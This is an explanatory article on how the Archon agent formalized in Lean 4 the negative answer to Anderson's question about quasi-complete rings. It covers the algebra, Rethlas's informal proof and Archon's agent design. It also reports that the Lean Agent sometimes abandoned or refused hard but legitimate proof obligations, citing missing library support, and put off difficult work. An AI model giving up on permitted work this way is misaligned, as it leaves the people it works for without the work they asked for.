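# How the Archon agent formalized the answer to Anderson's question in Lean 4

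## Anderson's question and what a Lean proof requires

Archon is an AI agent that rewrites mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In April 2026 its developers, a team led by Peking University, reported that Archon had completed a machine-checked answer to an open question in commutative algebra, the study of number-like systems called rings. The American mathematician Daniel D. Anderson had asked in 2014 whether every ring with a property called weak quasi-completeness also has a stronger one, quasi-completeness. The answer is no. Rethlas, another agent from the same team, found an argument that some ring has only the weaker property, and Archon turned it into 19,448 lines of Lean in about 80 hours of runtime. The team posted its preprint on 4 April, according to the news outlet Vozpópuli, and revised it in May.

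Anderson posed this problem as a question. His conjecture was about a neighbouring problem, and another mathematician proved it in 2016. Some accounts nevertheless describe the answer to his question as the proof of a conjecture. *Chinese AI cracks decade-old maths problem without human input* (2026), an article on Peking University's website, uses the word "conjecture" and adds that Anderson worked at the University of Iowa when he posed the problem and died in 2022. *On Some Open Problems in Commutative Algebra Resolved by Rethlas* (2026), by team members Jiang, Li and colleagues, labels the problem "Anderson's conjecture" and then reports a negative answer.

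### Rings, ideals and completions

A commutative ring is a set in which one can add, subtract and multiply under the usual rules, though not always divide. Examples include the integers and C[X], the set of polynomials in X with complex coefficients. An ideal is a subset of a ring that contains 0, is closed under addition, and contains the product of any of its members with any element of the ring. The multiples of 6 form an ideal of the integers, which is contained in a larger ideal, the multiples of 3. The ideal of multiples of 3 is maximal, meaning that the only ideal that strictly contains it is the whole ring.

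A local ring has exactly one maximal ideal, whereas the integers have one for every prime number. We can turn the integers into a local ring by choosing a prime, such as 5, and adding every fraction whose denominator is not a multiple of it. Then 2, 3 and 7 have inverses, and the only maximal ideal left consists of the fractions whose numerator is divisible by 5. This construction, called localization, also works on polynomials. The ring C[X,Y] localized at (X,Y) consists of fractions f/g of polynomials in two variables where g is not zero at the point (0,0). Its maximal ideal consists of the fractions where f is zero at that point.

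Both of these rings are Noetherian, which means that every ideal has a finite set of generators. Each member of the ideal is a sum of generators multiplied by ring elements. In the second ring, X and Y generate the maximal ideal.

If m is the maximal ideal of a local ring, then mᵏ is the ideal generated by all products of k elements of m. In the ring of fractions above, mᵏ consists of the fractions whose numerator is a multiple of 5ᵏ. In the polynomial example, it consists of the functions that vanish to order at least k at the origin. These powers define a notion of distance in which two elements are close if their difference lies in a high power of m.

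A sequence can bunch together in this sense and still have no limit in the ring, just as decimal approximations to √2 have no limit among the fractions. In C[X] localized at (X), for example, each of the polynomials 1, 1 + X, 1 + X + X²/2 and so on differs from the next by a multiple of a higher power of X. They approach eˣ, which is not a quotient of polynomials and so is not in the ring. Adding all such limits to a local ring gives its completion, which in this example is CX, the ring of formal power series. A ring is complete if it already contains these limits.

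The counterexample to Anderson's question is also a unique factorization domain, or UFD. A domain is a ring in which two nonzero elements never multiply to zero, and in a UFD every nonzero element without an inverse is a product of primes in essentially one way. The integers are a UFD. Polynomials in x, y and z, subject to the rule x² = yz, form a domain that is not a UFD. None of the three variables splits into simpler factors, so x·x and y·z are two different factorizations of the same element.

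### The two properties

Let R be a Noetherian local ring with maximal ideal m, and let A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … be a decreasing sequence of ideals. Write ⋂Aₙ for their intersection, the set of elements that lie in all of them. The definitions, as Cahen, Fontana and colleagues (2013), in *Open problems in commutative ring theory*, give them, are these:

- R is **quasi-complete** if, for every such sequence and every k ≥ 1, there is an index s with Aₛ ⊆ (⋂Aₙ) + mᵏ.
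- R is **weakly quasi-complete** if the same holds for every sequence with ⋂Aₙ = 0. The condition then reduces to Aₛ ⊆ mᵏ.

Roughly, in a quasi-complete ring, every decreasing chain of ideals gets arbitrarily close to its intersection. Weak quasi-completeness requires this only for chains whose intersection is zero.

The ring of fractions with denominators prime to 5 is quasi-complete but not complete. Every nonzero ideal of this ring is a power of m (counting the whole ring as the zeroth power), so a decreasing chain of ideals either stops at some ideal, which is then the intersection, or descends through the powers of m without end and has intersection zero. Both cases satisfy the definition of quasi-completeness. The ring is not complete because its completion, the ring of 5-adic integers, contains a square root of −1, and no fraction squares to −1.

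Completeness is therefore the strongest of the three properties. Claude Chevalley proved in 1943 that complete rings satisfy the condition for chains with intersection zero, and Anderson (2014), in *Quasi-complete Semilocal Rings and Modules*, observed that an easy change to the proof covers all chains. Completeness of the ring itself is more than the argument needs. Johnson (1976), in *A note on semilocal rings*, obtained the same conclusion from a weaker assumption, completeness of the lattice of ideals. (The term has an unrelated use: in nLab's *L-complete module*, a page of an online mathematics reference, a module is quasi-complete if its natural map to the completion is surjective. The fractions above would fail that test.)

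Quasi-completeness implies weak quasi-completeness. In the same 2014 volume as Anderson's chapter, Cahen and colleagues listed the converse as Problem 8a: "Is a weakly quasi-complete ring quasi-complete?"

If a chain in R has intersection I, its image in the quotient ring R/I, where every element of I becomes zero, has intersection zero. The condition Aₛ ⊆ I + mᵏ in R then becomes the weak condition in R/I. So R is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete, as Anderson had proved. His question is therefore whether a weakly quasi-complete ring can have a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

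Anderson had shown that a one-dimensional Noetherian local domain (one whose only prime ideals are 0 and m) has each of the two properties exactly when its completion is also a domain. The properties are therefore equivalent for these domains, so a domain that has only one of them must have dimension at least two.

### A ring that is not weakly quasi-complete

Chains that shrink to zero without getting small are easiest to see in dimension two. Let R be C[X,Y] localized at (X,Y), with maximal ideal m. Let sₙ(X) be the Taylor polynomial of eˣ − 1 of degree n:

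sₙ(X) = X + X²/2 + … + Xⁿ/n!

and let Aₙ be the ideal that Y − sₙ(X) and the elements of mⁿ⁺¹ generate together. Geometrically, Aₙ contains the functions that vanish to order at least n + 1 at the origin when one restricts them to the curve y = eˣ − 1.

The chain decreases. The new generator Y − sₙ₊₁(X) equals Y − sₙ(X) minus a multiple of Xⁿ⁺¹, and both terms lie in Aₙ. Every element of mⁿ⁺² also lies in Aₙ, because mⁿ⁺² is contained in mⁿ⁺¹.

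No Aₙ lies in m², because elements of m² have no linear terms and Y − sₙ(X) has linear part Y − X for every n.

The intersection is nevertheless zero. Suppose f lies in every Aₙ. Its denominator is invertible in R, so we can multiply by it and assume that f is a polynomial. We substitute the power series eˣ − 1 for Y. The generator Y − sₙ(X) becomes the tail of the exponential series, which starts at Xⁿ⁺¹, and every element of mⁿ⁺¹ also becomes a multiple of Xⁿ⁺¹. Hence f(X, eˣ − 1) is divisible by Xⁿ⁺¹ for all n, so it is the zero series. But a nonzero polynomial in X and eˣ is never identically zero, since for large real X the term with the highest power of eˣ outgrows the rest, and therefore f = 0.

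This chain breaks the weak condition at k = 2, so R is neither weakly quasi-complete nor quasi-complete. The failure can be explained in the completion CX,Y, where the generators Y − sₙ(X) converge to the power series Y − eˣ + 1. The multiples of this series form a prime ideal (one that contains a product only if it contains one of the factors), and by the computation above, this ideal contains no element of R except 0. More generally, Anderson had found that a Noetherian local domain is weakly quasi-complete if and only if every nonzero prime ideal of its completion contains a nonzero element of the domain.

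In Problem 8b, Anderson conjectured that polynomial rings in two or more variables over any field, localized at the origin, are never weakly quasi-complete. He proved this for countable fields, which exclude the complex numbers. Farley's *Quasi-Completeness and Localizations of Polynomial Domains* (2016) proved it for all fields by taking a power series that works over the smallest subfield, which is countable, and showing that it still works over the larger field. This settled 8b but left 8a open, because these rings are neither quasi-complete nor weakly quasi-complete and so cannot be used to distinguish the two conditions.

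### What Lean checks

Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof checker, in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all written as code. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, applies fixed logical rules and accepts a proof only if each step follows from them. Nothing outside the kernel has to be reliable, including the person or AI that wrote the code, because the kernel rejects faulty arguments. It cannot check whether a correct theorem is the one its author meant to state, so a person still has to read the definitions and the final statement.

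Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a library that volunteers maintain. It contains many thousands of definitions and proved theorems, any of which a new proof can use. Mathlib defines ideals, local rings and Noetherian rings, but not quasi-completeness, so the Anderson project had to define it.

A proof under construction has holes, and Lean marks them with the word `sorry`. Here is a small theorem, that an even number times itself is even, with its proof still missing:

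```lean
theorem even_square (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * n) := by
  sorry
```

Lean checks that the statement makes sense, issues a warning and carries on. Other theorems may use `even_square` as if it were true. Replacing `sorry` with `exact h.mul_right n`, which applies a Mathlib theorem about multiples of even numbers, completes the proof. Because Lean accepts `sorry`, an author can lay out a long argument first, with a `sorry` at each proof obligation (each statement that still needs a proof), and fill the holes in any order. But a file can also compile without proving anything. A single `sorry` left in the main theorem's proof, or in any result it depends on, leaves that theorem unproved.

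A Lean proof differs most from ordinary mathematical practice in how it handles citations. The written proof takes up little more than a page in the paper by Jiang and colleagues, who thank the mathematician Shiji Lyu for verifying it. Someone who checks such a proof can normally take a published theorem as given and confirm only that its hypotheses hold. In Lean, a journal reference is not enough, and the proof has a gap unless the cited theorem exists as checked code, in Mathlib or in the project. An author can instead assume the theorem without proof by declaring it an axiom, but then the kernel confirms only that the conclusion follows if the axiom is true. Leaving out one hypothesis while copying a theorem can make the axiom false, and anything can be proved from a false axiom.

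Proving a cited theorem may lead to further citations. For example, the written proof cites Farley's paper for the criterion about prime ideals of the completion, but Farley does not prove it there and cites Anderson's chapter instead. The written proof's main ingredient, a 2006 theorem by David Jensen about which complete rings are completions of UFDs, rests on earlier constructions by Raymond Heitmann and Susan Loepp. A formalization has to follow each chain of citations back to results already in Mathlib and prove everything in between. Here the chains ran through six papers, the oldest of which is Chevalley's from 1943.

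## The informal proof Archon was given

Archon worked from an informal proof, which Rethlas had written in a text file in ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean. The file contains three lemmas, a main theorem, and the full statement of each result that Rethlas took from the literature. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the team's preprint on the two agents, reproduces the file with only its formatting changed and also includes a tidier version with the same logic.

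The counterexample is a UFD A whose completion is not a UFD. Some element a is prime in A but not in the completion, so the quotient A/aA is not weakly quasi-complete, even though A is.

### From chains of ideals to the completion

Nobody can check every decreasing chain of ideals in a ring one by one. Rethlas relied instead on Anderson's three criteria for Noetherian local rings:

- The quotient criterion: a ring is quasi-complete if and only if all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete.
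- The completion criterion: a domain R is weakly quasi-complete if and only if every nonzero prime ideal of its completion contains a nonzero element of R.
- The one-dimensional criterion: a one-dimensional domain has either property if and only if its completion is a domain.

By the quotient criterion, it is enough to find a weakly quasi-complete ring A with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. The other two criteria express both conditions in terms of completions. The generic formal fiber of A is the set of prime ideals of its completion that contain no nonzero element of A. If the completion is a domain, its zero ideal belongs to this set. If no other ideal does, the generic formal fiber is trivial, and A is weakly quasi-complete by the completion criterion. So Rethlas needed a ring A with a trivial generic formal fiber and a prime element a such that A/aA is one-dimensional and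 has a completion that is not a domain.

Rethlas cites the completion criterion without proving it. An answer to the same problem by GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model that Ju and colleagues tried for comparison, includes a proof. Suppose that R is not weakly quasi-complete. Then some chain I₁ ⊇ I₂ ⊇ … has intersection zero but, for some k, no Iₙ lies in mᵏ. Modulo mʳ, for any r ≥ k, the chain eventually stops shrinking at a nonzero ideal. We can pick an element from each of these final ideals, for r = k, k + 1 and so on, so that each choice agrees with the one before it. The choices converge to a nonzero element c of the completion, and c lies in the ideal that each Iₙ generates there. Any multiple of c that belongs to R therefore lies in every Iₙ, so it is zero. The multiples of c thus form an ideal with no nonzero element of R, and a standard argument enlarges it to a prime ideal with the same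 property.

For the converse, suppose the completion has a nonzero prime ideal P that contains no nonzero element of R. For each n, let Iₙ be the ideal of elements of R that differ from an element of P by an element of the nth power of the completion's maximal ideal. The intersection of these ideals is zero, but some fixed power of R's maximal ideal contains none of them. The chain that ruled out C[X,Y] localized at (X,Y), which used Taylor polynomials of eˣ − 1, is an example.

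### The ring T and the ideal Q

Rethlas chose the completion first and looked for A afterwards. The completion is

T = Cx,y,z/(x² − yz),

the ring of power series in three variables in which x² and yz count as equal. Let M be its maximal ideal, which x, y and z generate. The substitution x = uv, y = u², z = v² respects the relation, since both x² and yz become u²v². It identifies T with the ring of power series in u², uv and v², which is part of Cu,v. Because Cu,v is a domain, so is T.

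The equation x² = yz describes a cone, and T, like a surface, has dimension two. The height of a prime ideal in a domain is the number of steps in the longest chain of prime ideals from zero up to that ideal, and the dimension of a local domain is the height of its maximal ideal. The line x = y = 0 lies on the cone, and Q = (x,y) is the ideal of elements of T that vanish on this line. Setting x and y to zero in T leaves Cz, which is a domain, so Q is prime. Its height is one.

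The proof depends on Q not being principal, meaning that no single element generates it. The obvious candidate, y, does not generate Q because x vanishes on the line but is not a multiple of y. To rule out every other candidate, Rethlas compares Q with M², the ideal generated by products of two elements of M.

An element of T is a power series up to multiples of x² − yz. These multiples have no constant or linear terms, so each element of T has a well-defined linear part. Elements of M² have linear part zero. For complex numbers α and β, the linear part of αx + βy is αx + βy itself, so this element lies in M² only when α = β = 0. So x and y are linearly independent modulo M².

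Now suppose that a single element g generates Q. Then x = gs and y = gt for some s and t in T. Let s₀ and t₀ be the constant terms of s and t. The difference x − s₀g equals g(s − s₀), a product of two elements of M, so it lies in M². Likewise, y − t₀g lies in M². Therefore t₀(x − s₀g) − s₀(y − t₀g) = t₀x − s₀y also lies in M². By independence, s₀ = t₀ = 0. Then s has no constant term, so x = gs is a product of two elements of M and lies in M². This contradicts independence, so Q is not principal.

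Rethlas's version is shorter. It argues that Q needs at least two generators because Q/MQ has dimension at least two over C. It deduces that x and y are independent from the fact that neither lies in M². That fact alone is not enough, since x and 2x are also both outside M², but comparing linear parts shows that x and y are independent.

### Jensen's theorem and the ring A

T is complete and therefore quasi-complete, so it cannot be the counterexample itself. Rethlas needed a smaller ring A whose completion is T, and A had to be a UFD with a trivial generic formal fiber.

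In *Characterization of completions of unique factorization domains*, Heitmann (1993) showed that a complete local ring is the completion of a UFD exactly when it is a field, a discrete valuation ring (DVR), or a ring of depth at least two in which no nonzero integer is a zero divisor. A DVR is a local domain whose maximal ideal is generated by one nonzero element, such as the ring of fractions whose denominators are not divisible by 5. Depth is the length of the longest sequence of elements of the maximal ideal in which each one is not a zero divisor modulo those before it. Heitmann's theorem gives a UFD with completion T, but no information about its generic formal fiber.

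The result that Rethlas used is Corollary 2.4 of Jensen (2006), in *Completions of UFDs with Semi-Local Formal Fibers*. Let T be any complete local ring with maximal ideal M such that T and T/M have the same number of elements, in the sense of infinite cardinalities, and let P be a prime ideal of T. A local UFD A with completion T, whose generic formal fiber has P as its largest member, exists in exactly two cases. In one, P is the zero ideal and T is a field or a DVR. In the other, the depth of T is at least two and P satisfies three conditions:

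1. P is not the maximal ideal, and it contains every associated prime of T. (An associated prime is a prime ideal that consists of all the elements whose product with some fixed element is zero.)
2. P contains no nonzero element of the prime subring, which consists of the integer multiples of 1.
3. P contains every prime ideal J that has height greater than one but for which the localization of T at J has depth one.

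Rethlas applied this with P = (0) and the ring T of the cone. The quotient T/M is C, which has the same cardinality as T because there are exactly as many power series over C as there are complex numbers. The sequence y, z shows that the depth is at least two. Since T is a domain, y is not a zero divisor, and modulo y the ring becomes Cx,z/(x²), where multiplication by z sends no nonzero element to zero. The depth cannot exceed the dimension, which is also two.

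The first condition holds because T is a domain, so its only associated prime is (0), which is not maximal. The second holds because (0) has no nonzero elements. For the third, T is Cohen–Macaulay, meaning that its depth equals its dimension, and so is its localization at any prime ideal J. The depth of that localization therefore equals the height of J, so the third condition applies to no ideals and holds vacuously. Jensen describes the third condition as by far the hardest to check in general, but notes that it holds automatically for a class of rings that includes the Cohen–Macaulay ones.

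An earlier theorem did not cover the case P = (0). Jensen recounts that Susan Loepp showed in 1997 how to build a UFD with a chosen generic formal fiber for rings such as T, but only when the chosen prime ideals are nonzero. The completion of a ring A built this way has a nonzero prime ideal that contains no nonzero element of A, so by the completion criterion A is not weakly quasi-complete.

Jensen's corollary gives a two-dimensional local UFD A with completion T and trivial generic formal fiber. By the completion criterion, A is weakly quasi-complete. The corollary's proof enlarges small subrings of T through infinitely many stages and gives no formula for the elements of A.

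### The quotient that fails

It remains to find a quotient of A that is not weakly quasi-complete. Since the generic formal fiber is trivial and Q is not zero, Q contains nonzero elements of A. The prime ideal q = Q ∩ A of A is therefore nonzero and has height at least one. Its height is also at most one, because T is faithfully flat over A and so the height of q cannot exceed that of Q.

In a UFD, every prime ideal of height one is principal. To see this for q, take a nonzero element of q and factor it into primes. One of the factors, a, must lie in q. Then aA is a nonzero prime ideal inside q, and it equals q because q has height one.

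The multiples of a in the larger ring T form an ideal aT, which lies in Q. If aT were prime, it would equal Q, because Q has height one. But Q is not principal, so aT is not prime and T/aT is not a domain.

T/aT is the completion of A/aA, which is a domain because a is prime in A, and has dimension one. A/aA is therefore not weakly quasi-complete by the one-dimensional criterion, so A is not quasi-complete by the quotient criterion, which answers Anderson's question.

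An explicit chain of ideals in A also violates the definition directly. Let Bₙ = (Q + Mⁿ) ∩ A. These ideals decrease, and their intersection is Q ∩ A = aA. At least one of x and y lies outside aT, since otherwise aT would be all of Q. Suppose it is x (the argument for y is the same). Then x also lies outside aT + Mᵏ for some k. Because T is the completion of A, for each n there is an element r of A with x − r in Mⁿ, and this r belongs to Bₙ. If n ≥ k, then r cannot lie in aA + mᵏ, where m is the maximal ideal of A, because x would then lie in aT + Mᵏ. Since the Bₙ decrease, none of them is contained in aA + mᵏ, but quasi-completeness requires that at least one is.

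### How Rethlas found the argument

Rethlas took about 45 minutes, according to Ju and colleagues. It ran on GPT-5.4 inside Codex, OpenAI's agent framework. One component wrote proofs and another checked them. Rethlas searched the literature with Matlas, the team's search engine for mathematical statements. Matlas converts a query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and returns the statements whose numbers are closest. The version Rethlas used covered about 13.6 million definitions, theorems, examples and remarks from papers on the preprint server arXiv.

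A first search found the published problem list and Farley's paper, and Rethlas reduced the problem to finding a weakly quasi-complete local ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. The localization of k[X,Y] at (X,Y), where k is a field, was already known not to be weakly quasi-complete, so Rethlas used Matlas to search for a weakly quasi-complete local ring with a quotient isomorphic to it. This search led to a 2019 paper by Sarah Fleming and colleagues on formal fibers, and Rethlas noted that this line of research might help.

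Rethlas first drafted three plans. Plan A was to build a weakly quasi-complete ring that maps onto a known bad ring, such as k[X,Y] localized at (X,Y), by adding new elements whose products with each other are zero. Plan B was to build a weakly quasi-complete domain by controlling its formal fibers, then look for a quotient by a non-prime ideal whose completion has an obvious obstruction. Plan C was to combine a bad ring S with the maximal ideal of a larger, weakly quasi-complete ring. Plans A and C made no clear progress. While working on them, Rethlas kept reading about rings and their completions, found Jensen's corollary, and proposed the ring T. This led to plan D, which became the proof. It controls formal fibers as in plan B, but takes the quotient by a prime element of a UFD.

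Ju and colleagues credit Matlas with finding Jensen's result. Matlas may have done so indirectly, because Rethlas's output lists no arXiv identifier for Jensen's paper. Rethlas could also search the web and had instructions to follow up references that Matlas suggested.

Retrieval clearly shaped the proof, but the web version of GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem another way, with a ring that the mathematician Masayoshi Nagata had constructed for a different purpose. Fix a prime p and let k be the field of rational functions in infinitely many variables u₁, u₂, … over the field with p elements. Nagata's ring contains every power series in X and Y whose coefficients are pth powers in k, and its completion is the full power series ring kX,Y. Every nonzero prime ideal of kX,Y contains some nonzero series f, and hence also fᵖ. In characteristic p, raising a series to the pth power raises each coefficient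 and each monomial to that power, so fᵖ lies in Nagata's ring. The ring is therefore weakly quasi-complete. Dividing it by the pth power of Y − u₁X − u₂X² − … gives the bad quotient.

This example is explicit, whereas Rethlas's ring depends heavily on the axiom of choice. As far as Ju and colleagues know, Rethlas's counterexample is new.

It is less clear what Rethlas was asked. Ju and colleagues write that they had it explore both a proof that the two properties coincide and a counterexample. But the problem statement in Rethlas's raw output ends with the instruction "Prove that there exists a weakly quasi-complete ring that is not quasi-complete." Rethlas also cites "the problem statement itself" as its source for the quotient criterion, so the statement was probably part of its input. Jiang and colleagues use the same sentence in their list of eight problems that Rethlas resolved, where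 the other seven are phrased as questions.

An agent with that instruction would not need to decide which answer is right, and plans A to D all aim at a counterexample. The team may have run separate attempts for the two answers, which would reconcile the accounts. The raw output is evidence that Rethlas found a counterexample, but not that it concluded on its own that one should exist.

Jiang and colleagues report that Rethlas produced its proofs without human intervention and that human experts verified them afterwards. Their four-step version of this proof uses the same rings and citations as the raw output.

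### What the proof takes from other papers

The informal proof is short because it cites its most difficult ingredients:

| Step | Support in the informal proof |
|---|---|
| Quotient criterion | Cited from the problem statement; due to Anderson |
| Completion criterion | Cited from Farley; due to Anderson |
| One-dimensional criterion | Cited from Anderson, as quoted in the problem statement |
| Existence of the UFD A | Cited from Jensen |
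| T is a complete two-dimensional Cohen–Macaulay domain of the right cardinality | Argued briefly from standard facts |
| Q is prime, has height one and is not principal | Proved, with some details left out |
| T and P = (0) satisfy Jensen's conditions | Checked one by one |
| A/aA is not weakly quasi-complete | Proved from standard facts and the one-dimensional criterion |

Archon had to prove the first four rows as well as the last four, and proving that A exists was by far the largest task. Jensen's paper does not contain a complete proof of this. Jensen proves one lemma under weaker assumptions than Loepp's and then relies on four further lemmas from Loepp's paper, remarking that "it is unnecessary to repeat the proof here." Archon could ignore the converse half of the corollary, since the counterexample requires only that A exists for one ring T and one ideal P.

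Standard facts that Mathlib lacks also add to the list. The counterexample does not depend on Chevalley's theorem that complete rings are quasi-complete, which the problem statement includes only as background. Using Nagata's ring would have made Jensen's theorem unnecessary too, but Archon would then have had to prove that the ring is Noetherian and has the right completion, two facts that GPT-5.4 Pro took from Nagata's book.

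## How Archon organizes a formalization

Archon runs inside Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets Claude models edit files and run commands. The model works from its context, the text it can read at a given moment, which includes its instructions, the code it has opened, error messages and its own earlier attempts. The context has a limited size, so on a long project Claude Code has to condense it from time to time or start a new session. Much of Archon's design concerns what information to give each new session.

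Archon's Plan Agent sets the strategy, its Lean Agent writes the code, and its Review Agent looks for stalls across sessions. After some preparation, the agents go through three phases, which Ju and colleagues call scaffolding, proving, and verification and polish.

### Preparing the project

A project starts with a collection of sources. Human experts prepare the papers with the agent's help, and Archon adds others it finds by searching. For the Anderson project, the sources were Rethlas's proof and the six papers it relies on. Archon could not download paywalled papers, so a person put those PDFs into the project's folder. Archon then extracted their text and rewrote it in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and formulas. It saved each paper as one file, such as `jensen_2006.md`, in a folder called `references`.

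As projects grew, agents collected more and more reference material and then struggled to find it. The fixed folder solves this problem. Archon also keeps the proof ideas it gathers separate from the original papers, so an agent can tell a published lemma from an AI's suggestion. Each agent opens only the files its current task requires, which keeps unrelated material out of its context.

The team can adapt the agents' instructions to each project. Ju and colleagues found that Archon wasted much less time on unpromising alternatives when they told the Plan Agent to follow the steps of references it judged trustworthy. But they advise against making this a rigid rule, because Archon sometimes finds an easier route than the published one.

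The public release of the software follows the same pattern. In the documentation for *Archon*, which the team publishes as frenzymath on the code-sharing site GitHub, the team asks users to supply as much source material as they can, including other papers that prove important theorems cited in the main paper.

### Scaffolding

In the first phase, the Lean Agent reads the informal proof and lays out the project. It divides the argument into files, writes the statement of each theorem in Lean, and puts a `sorry` wherever a proof is missing. The claim that the ideal Q is not principal, for example, could start out like this:

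```lean
theorem Q_not_isPrincipal : ¬ Submodule.IsPrincipal Q := by
  sorry
```

The sign ¬ means "not", and Mathlib treats ideals as a special case of submodules. An agent can already use this statement in the proof that T/aT is not a domain.

The finished project has 42 files, and its main parts correspond closely to the steps of the informal proof:

| Part of the project | Contents |
|---|---|
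| `Basic.lean` | Definitions of quasi-complete and weakly quasi-complete rings |
| `QuasiCompleteRing/` | The quotient, completion and one-dimensional criteria, and Chevalley's theorem |
| `CompleteDomain/` | The ring T and the ideal Q |
| `Jensen/` | The construction of the UFD A |
| `Main.lean` | The quotient A/aA and the final theorem |

The `Jensen` folder has about 15,000 lines, more than three quarters of the total, although the informal proof covers the step it formalizes with a single citation. No one can foresee everything such a step will need when the project is first laid out, so Archon may revise the layout as the proof develops.

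### The proving cycle

In the second phase, the Lean Agent tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. It writes code, has Lean check it, reads the error messages and tries again. When it gets stuck, it reports what went wrong to the Plan Agent, which reconsiders the strategy and sends back a revised task, such as trying another argument or proving a smaller lemma first.

Several Lean Agents can work on independent obligations at once. For instance, the proof that Q is not principal does not need the ring A, so one agent can work on it while another works on Jensen's construction. Version 0.1.0 of frenzymath's *Archon* assigns one agent to each file and by default runs at most eight at a time. The first few rounds typically take several hours because the agents clear all the easy obligations. Rounds are much shorter once only the difficult ones remain.

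Ju and colleagues assigned planning and writing code to separate agents because the Lean Agent became less persistent on difficult obligations as failed attempts accumulated in its context. In the version 0.1.0 documentation, frenzymath describes "surrender patterns", in which an agent stops work with an explanation such as "Mathlib lacks infrastructure". This may be true, but in the Anderson project, building the missing infrastructure was part of the task. The Plan Agent starts from a fresh context, so it can reassess an obligation without the full history of failures and then give the Lean Agent a narrower task.

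The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. The Lean Agent fails more often on harder obligations and may also be more likely to abandon them because they are hard, so the failures in its context may not be the only cause. But the remedy seems to have worked, since in the team's earlier trials the Plan Agent largely eliminated cases where the Lean Agent stalled or refused to continue.

Archon still tends to put off difficult work. When the written proof has a gap or Mathlib lacks the theory it needs, Archon sometimes defers the obligation or searches for loosely related material before trying a direct proof. It completed every obligation in the team's experiments, but Ju and colleagues worry that such delays could add up in much more complex projects. Instructing Archon to persist with a specific obligation noticeably speeds it up. The team considers case-by-case advice from a human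 formalization expert most effective, since an expert can judge which argument will be easiest to formalize with what Mathlib contains.

### Memory across sessions

When the team moved to harder projects, agents occasionally lost track of what they had tried and explored the same dead ends again, even with the Plan Agent. The team therefore shortened each round of planning and proving and had every agent write a summary of its session. In the public release, a status file contains the number of remaining `sorry`s, the solved and blocked theorems, and proof techniques that might be useful again. A journal describes what the agents attempted in each session, what failed and why.

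The Review Agent reads these records between sessions. A stall becomes clear only over several sessions, because an agent that has spent hours on a lemma may be close to finishing it or may keep retrying an idea that has failed. The Review Agent reports its findings to the Plan Agent, which can then change the strategy, and people can read the same reports to follow progress. The Review Agent does not change the proof itself.

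Records of this kind mattered in the Anderson project because Archon's first approach to constructing the ring A failed, and Archon had to restructure many connected files over several sessions to replace it.

Agents on a much larger project had the same trouble with memory. By September 2026, a team of Claude agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formalization has 13 million lines of Lean, over 600 times as many as the Anderson project. According to DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, early attempts failed because agents lost track of the project's state and duplicated each other's work. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that stores all the statements in a shared tree and tracks which proofs depend on which. Anthropic found the platform particularly helpful against memory degradation. Archon's written summaries serve a similar purpose, but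 they depend more on the agents to describe the project's state accurately.

### Verification and polish

Once the agents have filled every hole, Archon checks that the whole project compiles and contains no `sorry`, added axioms or other devices that make Lean accept a statement without proof. It then tries to simplify the proofs and extract lemmas that other projects could reuse.

The polishing has had limited success. Ju and colleagues describe Archon's code as verbose, with single proofs often running to hundreds of lines. The code tends to spell out each step as a written proof would, where an experienced Lean author might use a shorter idiom. The lemmas Archon extracts are mostly fragments of a particular proof, not general results, and their names often break Mathlib's conventions. These problems don't affect the proofs' correctness, but people would have to do considerable work before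 Mathlib could include them.

### Tools and models

Archon's most important tool for finding existing results is LeanSearch, a search engine for Mathlib that the team had published earlier. Mathlib contains over 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions, and an agent that needs one of them may not know its name. With LeanSearch, it can describe the result in ordinary words, such as "every prime ideal of height one in a UFD is principal", and get back the Mathlib entries that match best. Matlas searches research papers, whose theorems a Lean proof cannot use directly.

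If LeanSearch finds nothing suitable, Archon can conclude that it has to prove the result itself. But if the search is unreliable, Archon might spend hours proving a theorem that Mathlib already contains. For Archon, the team made the search more accurate and updated it to the latest versions of Lean and Mathlib.

Another tool connects the agents to Lean's language server, the program that supplies error messages to a code editor, so they can see why Lean rejected a line. Archon can also search the web for papers and, when the mathematics is unclear, ask another AI model for an informal argument. A memory system preserves failed approaches, useful techniques and the reasons for design decisions when Claude Code condenses the context or restarts.

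Ju and colleagues found that the model needed guidance on when and how to use its tools, not just access to them. They provide this guidance in instruction files called skills, adapted from an existing collection for Lean 4. The skills also describe how people usually work on a formalization and how to handle unusual cases.

Archon very probably used Claude Opus 4.6 for the Anderson project. Ju and colleagues say they used it in earlier trials, but for this project they mention only subscriptions to Claude Code. However, frenzymath's documentation for version 0.2.0 describes Archon as built on Claude Code and Opus 4.6, and refers to that model's behaviour "across all of our experiments". The team strongly recommends Opus 4.6 and found that Sonnet, a smaller Claude model, also works well but is less capable.

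The public release turns off Claude Code's permission requests so that Archon can run unattended. The model can then run any command and change any file that the user's account can access. The team says that Opus 4.6 never caused harm in its experiments but advises users to run Archon in an isolated environment or from an account with few privileges.

### Trials on FirstProof

Before the Anderson project, the team tested an earlier version of Archon on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems. Mathematicians had solved all ten but had not made their solutions public when AI systems first attempted them. OpenAI had released AI-written proofs for several of the problems, and the team gave Archon the proofs for Problems 4 and 6 to formalize.

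Ju and colleagues chose these two problems because Mathlib already contained most of the necessary background and because their difficulty lay in long symbolic arguments. They excluded Problems 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 because they rely on theories that Mathlib largely lacks, such as symplectic geometry and stochastic partial differential equations. Much of the difficulty in Problems 8, 9 and 10 is in designing an algorithm or finding the right construction. The trials therefore tested Archon under favourable conditions. The Anderson project was harder in this respect because Archon had to build most of the theory behind Jensen's theorem.

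| | Problem 4 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | About 50 hours | 30 hours |
| Cost | About $1,200 | About $750 |
| Mathematical help | One sentence | None |

Both costs are per-call charges for Opus 4.6 and come to roughly $25 per hour. About once a day, one mathematician spent around 20 minutes looking at the progress reports and some of the code. After Archon finished, the team ran an automatic check for `sorry`s and extra axioms, then spent about five minutes per problem reading the main statements and definitions.

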